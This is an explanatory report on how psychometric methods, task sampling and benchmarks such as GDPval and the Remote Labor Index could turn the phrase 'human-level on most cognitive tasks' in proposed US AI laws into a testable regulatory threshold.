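# Measuring "human-level on any cognitive task" as a regulatory threshold

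## Thresholds in AI law and the basics of mental testing

Human-level AI is a loose term for systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Researchers long used the idea to describe a distant goal, but lawmakers have begun to use it to define which systems a law covers, with duties or bans that apply once a system does as well as people on most cognitive tasks. A company would then have to know whether its system had reached that level, and an agency or a court would have to be able to check. Psychologists have compared people's mental abilities for more than a century, so their methods are an obvious place to start. However, they built those methods to compare people with one another, and how well the methods work for comparing people with machines is an open question.

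### Legal triggers

A law that regulates only some AI systems needs a trigger, a condition that brings a legal duty or ban into force. Without one, nobody can tell whom the duty binds. In other fields the trigger is often a count. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Technologies of our Time* that the EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify very large online platforms. The wording of a trigger matters as much as the number. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, notes that statutory definitions fix both a law's scope and an agency's authority to enforce it, and that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts meant.

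*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold for AI. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can easily measure this number and forecast it early on. A capability threshold applies once tests show that a system can do a specified thing, such as give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Companies adopted capability thresholds before regulators did, and by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this type. A risk threshold specifies the likelihood at which a given level of harm becomes unacceptable. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should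 have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are ideal in principle, but that risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which would then trigger safety measures. "Human-level on most cognitive tasks" is also a capability threshold. It is unusually broad because it covers nearly everything a mind does, while company policies mostly list particular dangerous skills.

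A human-level threshold appeals to legislators because everybody has some idea of what a person can do, while 10<sup>25</sup> operations means little to a voter or a judge. Research reviewed by LawAI found that policymakers tend to define AI by human-like performance, and AI researchers by technical function. The US Congress's first legal definition of AI, which Adams and colleagues date to 2018, included any artificial system built to "think or act like a human". A human standard also seems to stay fixed as technology improves. By contrast, US export controls of the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by its processing speed, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents able to outperform people generally would unsettle legal doctrines that base the legitimacy of institutions on their human origins,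 which gives lawmakers some reason to mark the point where machines overtake people.

A compute threshold cannot mark human-level ability, because the amount of compute needed to reach a given ability keeps changing. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. An ability that requires 10<sup>25</sup> training operations today would need about 10<sup>24</sup> in two years at the slow rate and under 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> at the fast one. Developers can also shift compute from training to use, by letting a finished model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that requires 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses more compute when answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*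 (2025) suggests counting both, as a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, but acknowledges that the measure is imperfect.

Even a perfect measure of training compute could not show that a system has matched an average adult, because no number of training operations corresponds to an adult's performance. Ansari and Koessler and colleagues therefore keep compute as a first filter to pick out the models worth examining. Finding out whether one of those models performs like a person requires tests that people have also taken.

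### Four tests and five people

Suppose a psychologist gives four short tests to five people. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Vocabulary (words known, of 40) | Number series (solved, of 20) | Mental rotation (solved, of 20) | Symbol matching (pairs in two minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 35 | 12 | 11 | 45 |
| Ben | 30 | 10 | 17 | 60 |
| Carla | 25 | 14 | 14 | 50 |
| Dov | 20 | 8 | 5 | 55 |
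| Elif | 15 | 6 | 8 | 40 |
| Mean | 25 | 10 | 11 | 50 |

Each word, puzzle or pair is an item, and the four tests together make up a battery. (These terms follow the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body.) Ada knows 35 words out of 40. Whether that is a good score depends on who else took the test. Four of the five people scored lower, so Ada's percentile rank, the percentage of scores below a given score, is 80. If 1,000 adults took the test and 550 of them scored below 35, Ada's percentile rank would drop to 55 with the same score.

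A norm sample is the group of people whose scores set a test's scale. A good one mirrors a stated population. The Woodcock-Johnson III, an American test battery, has norms from 8,818 people aged 2 to over 90. Its technical manual reports that the sample matches the 2000 US census on region, community size, sex, race, education and occupation (McGrew, 2023, *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*). The NCME glossary has a separate term, user norms, for scores from whoever happened to take a test, such as a group of volunteers. The difference matters for AI because "human-level" is a claim about where a system stands relative to some group of people, so the same system can get a different verdict when the group changes.

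If Ada took a fresh version of the vocabulary test tomorrow, her score would probably differ a little because of luck with the words or a bad night's sleep. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such errors. The standard error of measurement gives the typical size of these errors in points, and equals the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 8 words and a reliability of 0.84, it is 8 × √0.16, or 3.2 words. Ada's true score, which is her average over an endless run of equivalent tests, could easily be 32 or 38.

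A test can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. If the psychologist wraps the number puzzles in long sentences, weak readers will lose marks for their reading. If every word in the vocabulary test comes from sailing, the test leaves out most of what people mean by vocabulary. A battery that works well for spotting learning difficulties in children may be a poor basis for some other decision, so each new use requires new evidence of validity.

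### The general factor

Correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Take each person's distance from the mean, x on one test and y on the other, and compute

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²).

For vocabulary the distances are 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10, and for number series 2, 0, 4, −2 and −4. The products add up to 70, the squares to 250 and 40, and 70 / √10,000 gives a correlation of 0.7. Doing the same for every pair of tests fills in this table, apart from the last column:

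| | Vocabulary | Number series | Mental rotation | Symbol matching | Loading on general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Number series | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Mental rotation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Symbol matching | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.53 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, even though knowing words and rotating shapes look like quite different skills. Real test scores show the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold.

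For *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman tested how finely children at a village school could discriminate in three senses, and collected three gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations between the two sets were positive, averaging 0.38. Unreliable measurements lower correlations, so Spearman divided the average by √(0.55 × 0.25), a term for how well each set agreed with itself, and got roughly 1. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left the question of what that function might be for later.

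Factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of this work, replaces many correlated scores with a few new variables. The simplest version puts all the tests on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences among the test takers. This weighted sum is the general factor, or *g*. It captures 61 percent of the differences among the five people above, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent as typical for human test batteries. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for. In the example, that share is about 75 percent for vocabulary and 28 percent for symbol matching. Real loadings vary at least as much as those in the example. In an analysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19,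 McGrew found loadings on *g* from 0.25 to 0.86.

The general factor, *g*, describes how people differ from one another, not how many things any of them can do. Suppose all five people take a course, and each then knows five more words and solves four more number series. They can all do more, but their distances from the mean are unchanged, and so are the correlations, the loadings and the 61 percent. One person tested alone has no general factor, since there is nobody to differ from. Krakauer notes that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to their number. A lawmaker who writes "general" into a bill almost certainly means the number of abilities, or at least their range.

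### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

A single factor never accounts for everything. Vocabulary and reading go together more closely than *g* alone would predict, and so do different tests of speed. The standard map of these clusters is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three layers. General ability sits at the top. Below it come the broad abilities, and each of those covers a number of narrow ones, such as deduction or associative memory. Researchers have identified more than 80 narrow abilities, by the count in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*. Ten broad abilities come up most often:

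| Broad ability | Symbol | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge | Gc | Vocabulary, general information and cultural knowledge |
| Fluid reasoning | Gf | Solving new problems without relying on prior knowledge |
| Working memory | Gwm | Holding information in mind while using it |
| Learning efficiency | Gl | Taking in and storing new material |
| Retrieval fluency | Gr | Calling up stored material quickly |
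| Visual processing | Gv | Perceiving and mentally manipulating shapes and images |
| Auditory processing | Ga | Analysing and combining sounds |
| Processing speed | Gs | Doing simple mental tasks fast |
| Quantitative knowledge | Gq | Learned mathematics |
| Reading and writing | Grw | Decoding, comprehension, spelling and composition |

The list of broad abilities is not fully settled. Some versions stop at the first eight, and *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, describes an update with sixteen. Such revisions are ordinary in psychology, but if a statute required human level on "most" broad abilities, going from eight to sixteen would raise the threshold from five abilities to nine.

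Cattell, Horn and Carroll never agreed on a single theory. The test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, while two test batteries were in development. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, reports that the label came to annoy them both, and recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. Horn and Carroll disagreed mainly about *g*, the top layer. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, while Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction that didn't correspond to any ability.

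### A summary or a cause

The dispute is between two interpretations of *g*. On the statistical interpretation, *g* summarizes a table of correlations. On the causal interpretation, *g* reflects something in people, perhaps mental speed or some property of the brain, that makes them do better or worse on mental tests generally. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the contrast with thermometers and economic indexes. Readings from a set of cheap thermometers correlate because temperature affects them all. An economic index also combines many figures into one, but it does not cause those figures.

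A positive manifold can arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind has ten basic processes, strength in one is unrelated to strength in another, and every test draws equally on six of them. Any two tests must then share at least two processes, so their scores will correlate at 2/6, or 0.33, or higher. Factor analysis would find a general factor even though nothing in the mind corresponded to it. This explanation, called sampling theory, goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916. Mutualism, a more recent rival, holds that abilities strengthen one another as people grow up. For example, a larger vocabulary helps with reasoning, and better reasoning helps people learn words. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a simple mutualism model and a simple one-factor model imply exactly the same table of correlations, so giving more tests of the same kind to more people could not distinguish them.

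Other evidence might help decide between mutualism and a plain *g* theory. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed young people aged 14 to 25 and found that those with better vocabularies went on to gain more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this result, but a plain *g* theory does not. Defenders of *g* reply that it is remarkably stable. Factors from test batteries that different teams built independently correlate above 0.95, according to research that Krakauer cites, and *g* predicts school and job performance. These facts make *g* a dependable summary of human differences, but they don't identify its cause, and van der Maas and colleagues complain that a century of research has produced no consensus on one. Even Carroll, who was committed to *g*, allowed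 that it might be a "mathematical artifact".

Whether *g* is a cause or a summary makes little difference to most everyday uses of mental tests, because a good summary predicts well whatever lies behind it. It matters a great deal when applying the results to a new kind of test taker, such as an AI system. If *g* is a cause, and the same cause operates in the new test taker, then high scores on a few tests that correlate strongly with *g* are evidence about its untested abilities. If *g* is a summary of how human abilities happen to overlap or develop together, that inference holds for people but needs separate evidence for anything else.

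## Turning the statutory wording into a claim that can be tested

Members of the US Congress have put the human-level idea into at least four texts since July 2025, with different wording each time. The earliest, Senator Mike Rounds's *S. 2604* (2025), would have set up a Defense Department committee to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broad, human-like ability. It defined AGI as AI that could potentially "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The annual defense act that became law in December 2025 created a similar committee. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the act contained the same definition, but section 1535 of the final text leaves AGI undefined. The omission probably does little harm, since the committee only has to study and advise.

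In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which defines "artificial superintelligence" by three conditions that a system must meet together. First, the system must enable a device or program to work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives. Second, it must enable the device or program to match or exceed people "across most domains or tasks", including those that involve decisions, learning and adaptation. Third, it must have the potential to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control.

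However, developers' duties under S. 2938 depend on training compute, not on this definition. Developers who use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a system would have to join a federal testing program and hand over code, data or model weights on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The Department of Energy would use the results to advise Congress on whether superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A vague definition can work for that purpose because nobody has to prove in court that a system meets it.

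Early in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarized a bill that attaches criminal penalties to nearly the same words. Nobody could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The ban would also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it compared with people in other respects. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". (A private member's bill in the UK has a similar aim, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, but such bills rarely become law.)

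At that point the sponsors had not released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The definition they unveiled on September 23 was narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, also uses "exceeds" rather than "matches".

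| Text | Comparison with people | Breadth | Other conditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, July 2025 | Match or exceed | Most cognitive tasks | "Potential" is enough | A committee studies AGI |
| Defense act, December 2025 | None | None | None | A committee studies AGI |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Match or exceed | Most domains or tasks | Autonomy **and** possible self-modification | The Energy Department advises Congress |
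| Sanders and Casar, summary, September 2026 | Match or exceed | A broad range of domains or tasks | **Or** ability to disempower humanity | Ban, with prison terms |
| Sanders-Casar bill, as Stan reports it | Exceed | Most domains or tasks | **Or** ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Ban, with prison terms |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" could decide a case. On some tasks, such as reading a clock or counting the people in a photograph, nearly every adult gets full marks. A machine can match people on these tasks but can't exceed them unless speed or cost also counts. If 110 of 200 test tasks are that easy, a machine with perfect marks on all 200 matches or exceeds people on every task but exceeds them on at most 90. It would meet the human-performance condition in S. 2938 without exceeding people on most tasks.

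Whether a definition joins its conditions with "and" or "or" matters at least as much. A system that could do everything a person can, but only in short sessions under close direction, would not meet the definition in S. 2938 but would still fall under the Sanders-Casar ban. The ban would also cover some systems well below human level. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further prohibition on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions.

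### Which tasks, and how many of them

"Most domains or tasks" can be counted in two ways. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks in ten domains, with 55 tasks in language and five in each of the other nine domains. A system that matches people on every language task and nothing else is human-level on 55 percent of tasks but in only 10 percent of domains. The statutory "or" seems to favor a prosecutor who counts tasks over a defense lawyer who counts domains. But the wording doesn't define what counts as one task, so the regulator could bring the system's share of tasks below half by merging some of the language tasks.

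"A broad range" is even harder to define because it isn't a fraction. Thirty tasks out of 100 might be a broad range if they came from ten fields, while 55 might not be if they all came from one. The loosest readings may well include models already on sale. A third phrase, "virtually all domains", appears in the opening section of S. 2938, in which the senators describe where AI is heading.

Forecasts give some idea of how much the unit of counting matters. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites surveys in which experts' median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both dates look late now, but they are 69 years apart even though the two ideas sound alike.

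### Which people

According to Aguilera Briones, a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" has at least three hidden parameters: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The statutes don't specify which humans, so "human" might mean the median adult, a well-educated adult, somebody who does the task for a living, or the best person in the world at it.

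Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one way to settle this in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They grade systems by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. They grade breadth separately, as narrow or general. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on some. They rate the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging.

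On this scale, "superintelligence" means a general system at the top level, Superhuman. A system could meet the human-performance conditions in the US bills at a much lower level. If it matched the median skilled adult on most tasks and met the other two conditions in S. 2938, it would be an artificial superintelligence under that bill but a Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale, three levels below Superhuman.

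A system's percentile among skilled adults can be very different from its percentile among all adults. If 2 percent of adults can write a computer program, a system that matches the median programmer outperforms the 98 percent who can't program and half of those who can, which puts it at the 99th percentile of all adults. On a task that everybody can do, such as following a conversation, the two percentiles are the same. A regulator who chose "skilled adults" would have to define who counts as skilled for each task, because including everybody who once took a programming course sets a much lower standard than including only working engineers.

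Using professionals as the comparison also sets a standard that no single professional could meet. The system has to match the median lawyer at law, the median accountant at accounting and the median translator at translation.

### Cost, speed and modification

AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes in *Human-Level AI* (2014) between matching a person at any cost and matching a person at human cost. A system that needs $10 billion a year to reproduce one person's work is human-level only in the first sense. A definition could also require equal quality, but then machines that replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply would still be below human level.

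Which sense suits a law depends on the law's purpose. For effects on employment, the relevant standard is performance at human cost, since no employer would pay billions to replace a clerk. AI Impacts argues that the any-cost sense matters more for whether a system might acquire resources illicitly or cause destruction. Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", according to a statement from his office, so the ban should probably ignore cost. Some time limit still makes sense, because a machine that takes a year to do a ten-minute task hasn't matched human performance in a way that would concern legislators.

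The law must also identify the system under test. Both S. 2938 and the summary by Sanders and Casar cover AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed abilities. Without this wording, a developer could release a model just below the threshold and let customers add the missing abilities. Testing the model as sold is therefore not enough, and evaluators would also have to try giving it tools, more time to reason, memory that lasts between sessions, or further training.

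"Easily" also needs a numerical limit. A regulator might allow two engineers, four weeks and $100,000 of computing, then test the best version they could build. One successful modification would prove that the system can reach the threshold, but ten failed ones would show only that those engineers didn't find a way. "Potential", the word in S. 2604, is broader still and might include whatever a model could do after years of further development.

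### One profile, five readings

The table below gives an invented capability profile, which lists a system's score on each of the ten broad abilities in CHC theory. We assume that skilled workers, meaning people whose jobs depend on the ability, average 1.2 standard deviations above other adults, and that scores in both groups follow a normal curve. The last column gives the system's cost per task as a multiple of a person's.

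| Ability | Percentile among all adults | Percentile among skilled workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge | 99 | 88 | 0.01 |
| Fluid reasoning | 79 | 34 | 6 |
| Working memory | 66 | 21 | 2 |
| Learning efficiency | 7 | Below 1 | 5 |
| Retrieval fluency | 99 | 84 | 0.01 |
| Visual processing | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| Auditory processing | 62 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Processing speed | Above 99 | 95 | 0.01 |
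| Quantitative knowledge | 98 | 79 | 0.2 |
| Reading and writing | 95 | 66 | 0.05 |

Each of these five readings is a reasonable interpretation of "human-level":

| Reading | Abilities that pass | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult, most abilities, any cost | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Median adult, every ability, any cost | 8 of 10 | No |
| Median adult, most abilities, at no more than a person's cost | 5 of 10 | No |
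| Median skilled worker, most abilities, any cost | 5 of 10 | No |
| Median skilled worker, most abilities, any cost, after an easy modification | 6 of 10 | Yes |

The modification in the last row is an add-on memory that raises learning efficiency to the 58th percentile of skilled workers. Changing this one score out of ten changes the verdict. Under the wording of the Sanders-Casar summary, the third and fourth rows would also be in doubt, since five abilities out of ten aren't "most" but could easily be "a broad range". The system would clearly fail a best-expert standard, because it would fall short on all ten abilities. Even at the 99.7th percentile in processing speed, its strongest ability, it would be behind hundreds of thousands of American adults.

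### Most people are not human-level at everything

The second reading, at or above the median adult on every ability, may sound like a description of an ordinary person. In fact very few people meet it. Suppose that every pair of the ten abilities correlates at 0.5, which is close to the average in the earlier example of four tests and five people, and that the scores are jointly normal. Measured from the median, each score then behaves like the sum of two independent parts with equal spread: a part C that all ten scores share, and a part S<sub>i</sub> that belongs to ability i alone. (The shared part is a device for the calculation and need not correspond to anything in the mind.)

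A person is above the median on ability i when C + S<sub>i</sub> > 0, or S<sub>i</sub> > −C. To be above the median on all ten abilities, −C must be smaller than all ten specific parts. −C and the ten specific parts are eleven independent numbers from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The probability is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If the abilities were unrelated, it would be 1 in 1,024.

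The same argument applies to "most". Since −C is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, the number of abilities on which a person is above the median is equally likely to be any number from zero to ten. Five of those eleven numbers are six or more, so about 45 percent of adults are at or above the median on most of the abilities.

A legislator who writes "every ability" therefore sets a standard that ten people in eleven would fail. That standard also gets stricter as psychologists divide abilities more finely. With the eight broad abilities in some versions of CHC theory, 1 person in 9 would pass, and with the sixteen in a recent revision, 1 in 17. The share who would pass a standard of "most abilities" changes only from 44 to 47 percent. For half of all adults to pass on every one of ten abilities, the law would have to set the threshold at roughly the 14th percentile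 for each.

### Matching people everywhere means exceeding them in many places

A person who is at the median on all ten abilities is unusual but not remarkable in any one of them. A machine that reached the median on all ten would probably look very different, because machine abilities develop unevenly and it would qualify only when the slowest one caught up. AI Impacts argues that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at each mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them. In the invented profile, the developers have only learning efficiency and visual processing left to improve. When the weaker of the two reaches the median, the system will already be at or above the 95th percentile of adults on five other abilities, even if nothing else about it has changed.

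This assumes that profiles stay uneven. Aguilera Briones cites a psychometric proposal by 33 researchers that found a "jagged" profile in recent systems, strong in knowledge-heavy areas and very weak in storing long-term memories. Developers might even out such profiles by improving the weak abilities. That would shrink the gap when a system qualifies only if the strong abilities stopped improving or had little room to improve. Abilities already far above the median would stay there.

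One alternative is to call a machine human-level when it is competitive with a person overall, with some talents above human level and some gaps below it. AI Impacts is wary of this definition because it is hard to make precise. Companies will pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman. But AI Impacts also points out a problem with the stricter definition, which requires a machine to match people on every ability. Whatever people fear or hope from human-level AI may arrive before any machine technically qualifies, so a ban based on that definition could take effect after the danger it was meant to prevent. A ban that required a match on "most" abilities would take effect earlier, but it would also cover systems with serious gaps.

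### Families of definition

The five readings above all count abilities at which a system matches people, but other definitions measure something else. Aguilera Briones sorts published definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, economic substitution for workers, a position in a scheme of capabilities, a psychometric profile, and efficiency in acquiring new skills. On a sixth, deflationary position, the term AGI does not allow a yes-or-no answer. Definitions based on skill acquisition, such as the AI researcher François Chollet's, give little credit for doing well at a familiar task, because they measure how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar one.

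Aguilera Briones's framework, DAF-AGI, scores each family of definitions on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from it, who certifies the result, who can check it and who may revise it. As a trial, Aguilera Briones applied all six positions to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified under the performance family, but not under the capability, psychometric or skill-acquisition families. It could not be decided under the economic family without evidence that the systems were replacing workers, and the deflationary position rejects the question.

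These verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to current systems. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the trial alone, and acknowledges that other people would have to repeat the exercise to validate the framework. Another scorer might well put a borderline definition in a different family. But the basic result doesn't depend much on the scores, because task performance, displaced labor and speed of learning are different quantities, and a system can rank high on one and low on another.

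The statutory phrases mostly belong to the performance family, which at least makes them testable once somebody supplies the missing parameters. A complete version might look like this:

> After at most four weeks and $100,000 of modification, the system scores at or above the median of US adults aged 18 to 65 on at least 60 percent of the tasks in a published list, within the time allowed to those adults and at any running cost.

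An evaluator could determine whether this claim is true of a given system. Every figure in it is a policy choice, and if Congress doesn't make those choices, an agency, a court or the developer's own lawyers will. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition written by a company that profits from a particular verdict is suspect as a public standard, just as a safety standard would be if the regulated firm had written it. Congress could settle most of the figures quickly, but the published list would take longer because nobody has a complete inventory of cognitive tasks to draw it from.

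## Defining the universe of cognitive tasks and drawing a sample

A published list of cognitive tasks would run to many thousands of entries, so an evaluator would have to test a few hundred and draw a conclusion about the rest. Psychologists call this domain sampling, and it works like an opinion poll. A pollster can estimate how millions of people will vote from a thousand interviews, provided the pollster has a list of voters and picks names from it by a known rule. In domain sampling, the electorate is replaced by the task universe, which is the full set of tasks that a claim covers.

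If every task in the universe has the same chance of selection, the share of sampled tasks that a system passes estimates p, the share it would pass in the whole universe. For a sample of n tasks, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 tasks and p at 60 percent, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so about 95 percent of samples would give an estimate within 5 points of p. As long as the universe is much larger than the sample, its size barely affects the error, so 400 tasks give as precise an estimate for a universe of 20 million tasks as for one of 20,000.

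Tasks can have unequal chances of selection, as long as the evaluator knows those chances and gives more weight to tasks that were less likely to be selected. If nobody has listed the universe of tasks, or if tasks were chosen because they were readily available, the evaluator can still calculate a margin of error, but it doesn't apply to tasks outside the test.

### Three ways to list the tasks

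A regulator could start from a taxonomy of abilities, such as CHC theory, and write tasks for each narrow ability. That would cover the mental skills in which people differ. But psychologists found those abilities by correlating differences in test scores, so the taxonomy can miss tasks that every adult can do. For example, following a conversation in a noisy kitchen while cooking may be hard for a machine, but it is unlikely to appear in a human ability test. Standard batteries also consist mostly of short tasks for one person at a desk. They leave out negotiation, work with physical objects, projects that last for months and learning that builds up over weeks. Other taxonomies, such as Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties, would produce a different list of tasks.

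Tests made for people never include tasks that no person can do, such as comparing all the clauses in 50,000 contracts overnight. Adding such tasks to the universe would raise the share of tasks on which a machine is at or above human level, since people would score zero on them, but leaving them out would hide abilities that a ban on dangerous systems might well be meant to cover.

The second source, O\*NET, is probably the closest thing to a ready-made universe of tasks. It is a US Department of Labor database that describes jobs by the tasks they involve, and it contains 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations, according to *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). The government also publishes employment and wage figures by occupation, so a regulator could weight the tasks by how many people do them or by how much those people earn. O\*NET includes physical work, so someone would have to decide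 whether tasks such as fitting a pipe count as cognitive.

O\*NET leaves out unpaid activities, such as raising a child, maintaining a friendship or deciding how to vote. It also describes what workers do in a job but not the months they spent learning to do it. The definition in S. 2938 explicitly includes tasks that involve learning and adaptation, so a universe without them would miss part of it.

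O\*NET entries also have to be turned into test items. "Prepare adjusting journal entries" could mean twenty minutes of bookkeeping or a week of untangling a bankrupt firm's accounts, so somebody has to choose particular accounts with particular errors. This choice is a second stage of sampling, and it is rarely random even when the first stage is. Some entries are so general that covering them means little. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Retrieve information from electronic sources", which could describe part of almost any office job.

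The easiest list to assemble is a collection of existing benchmarks, the tests AI researchers use to compare systems. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto O\*NET. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 percent of US workers. The paper estimates that management work is 88 percent digital and legal work 70 percent, but they accounted for only 1.4 percent and 0.3 percent of the tasks. Only two of the benchmarks are mainly about social skills, and two are about physical work. A language model did the mapping, but human annotators agreed with it about 90 percent of the time, so classification errors can't explain gaps this large.

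Pooling benchmarks adds limited coverage because they tend to share the same gaps. A set of 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5 percent of the work domains in O\*NET, while GDPval, a benchmark with 220 public tasks, covered 47.8 percent alone.

A regulator might do better to sort tasks into a grid. Twenty subject areas, ten abilities, three lengths of task (minutes, days, months) and two settings (alone or with other people) would give 1,200 cells. A grid at least makes omissions visible, such as an empty cell for months of learning alongside other people. But no survey shows how much each cell should count, so the weights would be a policy choice.

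### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of two well-known tests that have tried to sample real jobs. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP and took the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60 percent of its O\*NET tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Other experts compare a model's output with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

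GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. It covers the highest-earning occupations rather than a random sample. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, however many people it employs, so the overall score doesn't estimate performance across the US economy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, bringing the total to 80 occupations, but it doesn't weight the new tasks by GDP either.

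The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers and bought work they had already done, at an average of $41 per project. After filtering these projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. They excluded physical work, teamwork, contact with clients, work that takes time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking) and anything that their web-based viewer couldn't display. They dropped most legal work for privacy reasons. They also left out content writing and related categories, because AI systems could already do many of those projects. The sample leans toward video, 3D modeling, design and architecture.

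| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | O\*NET and wage data | Upwork categories |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as a pass | Expert rates the work as good as a professional's, or better | Evaluator thinks a client would accept it as readily as the professional's |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
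| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
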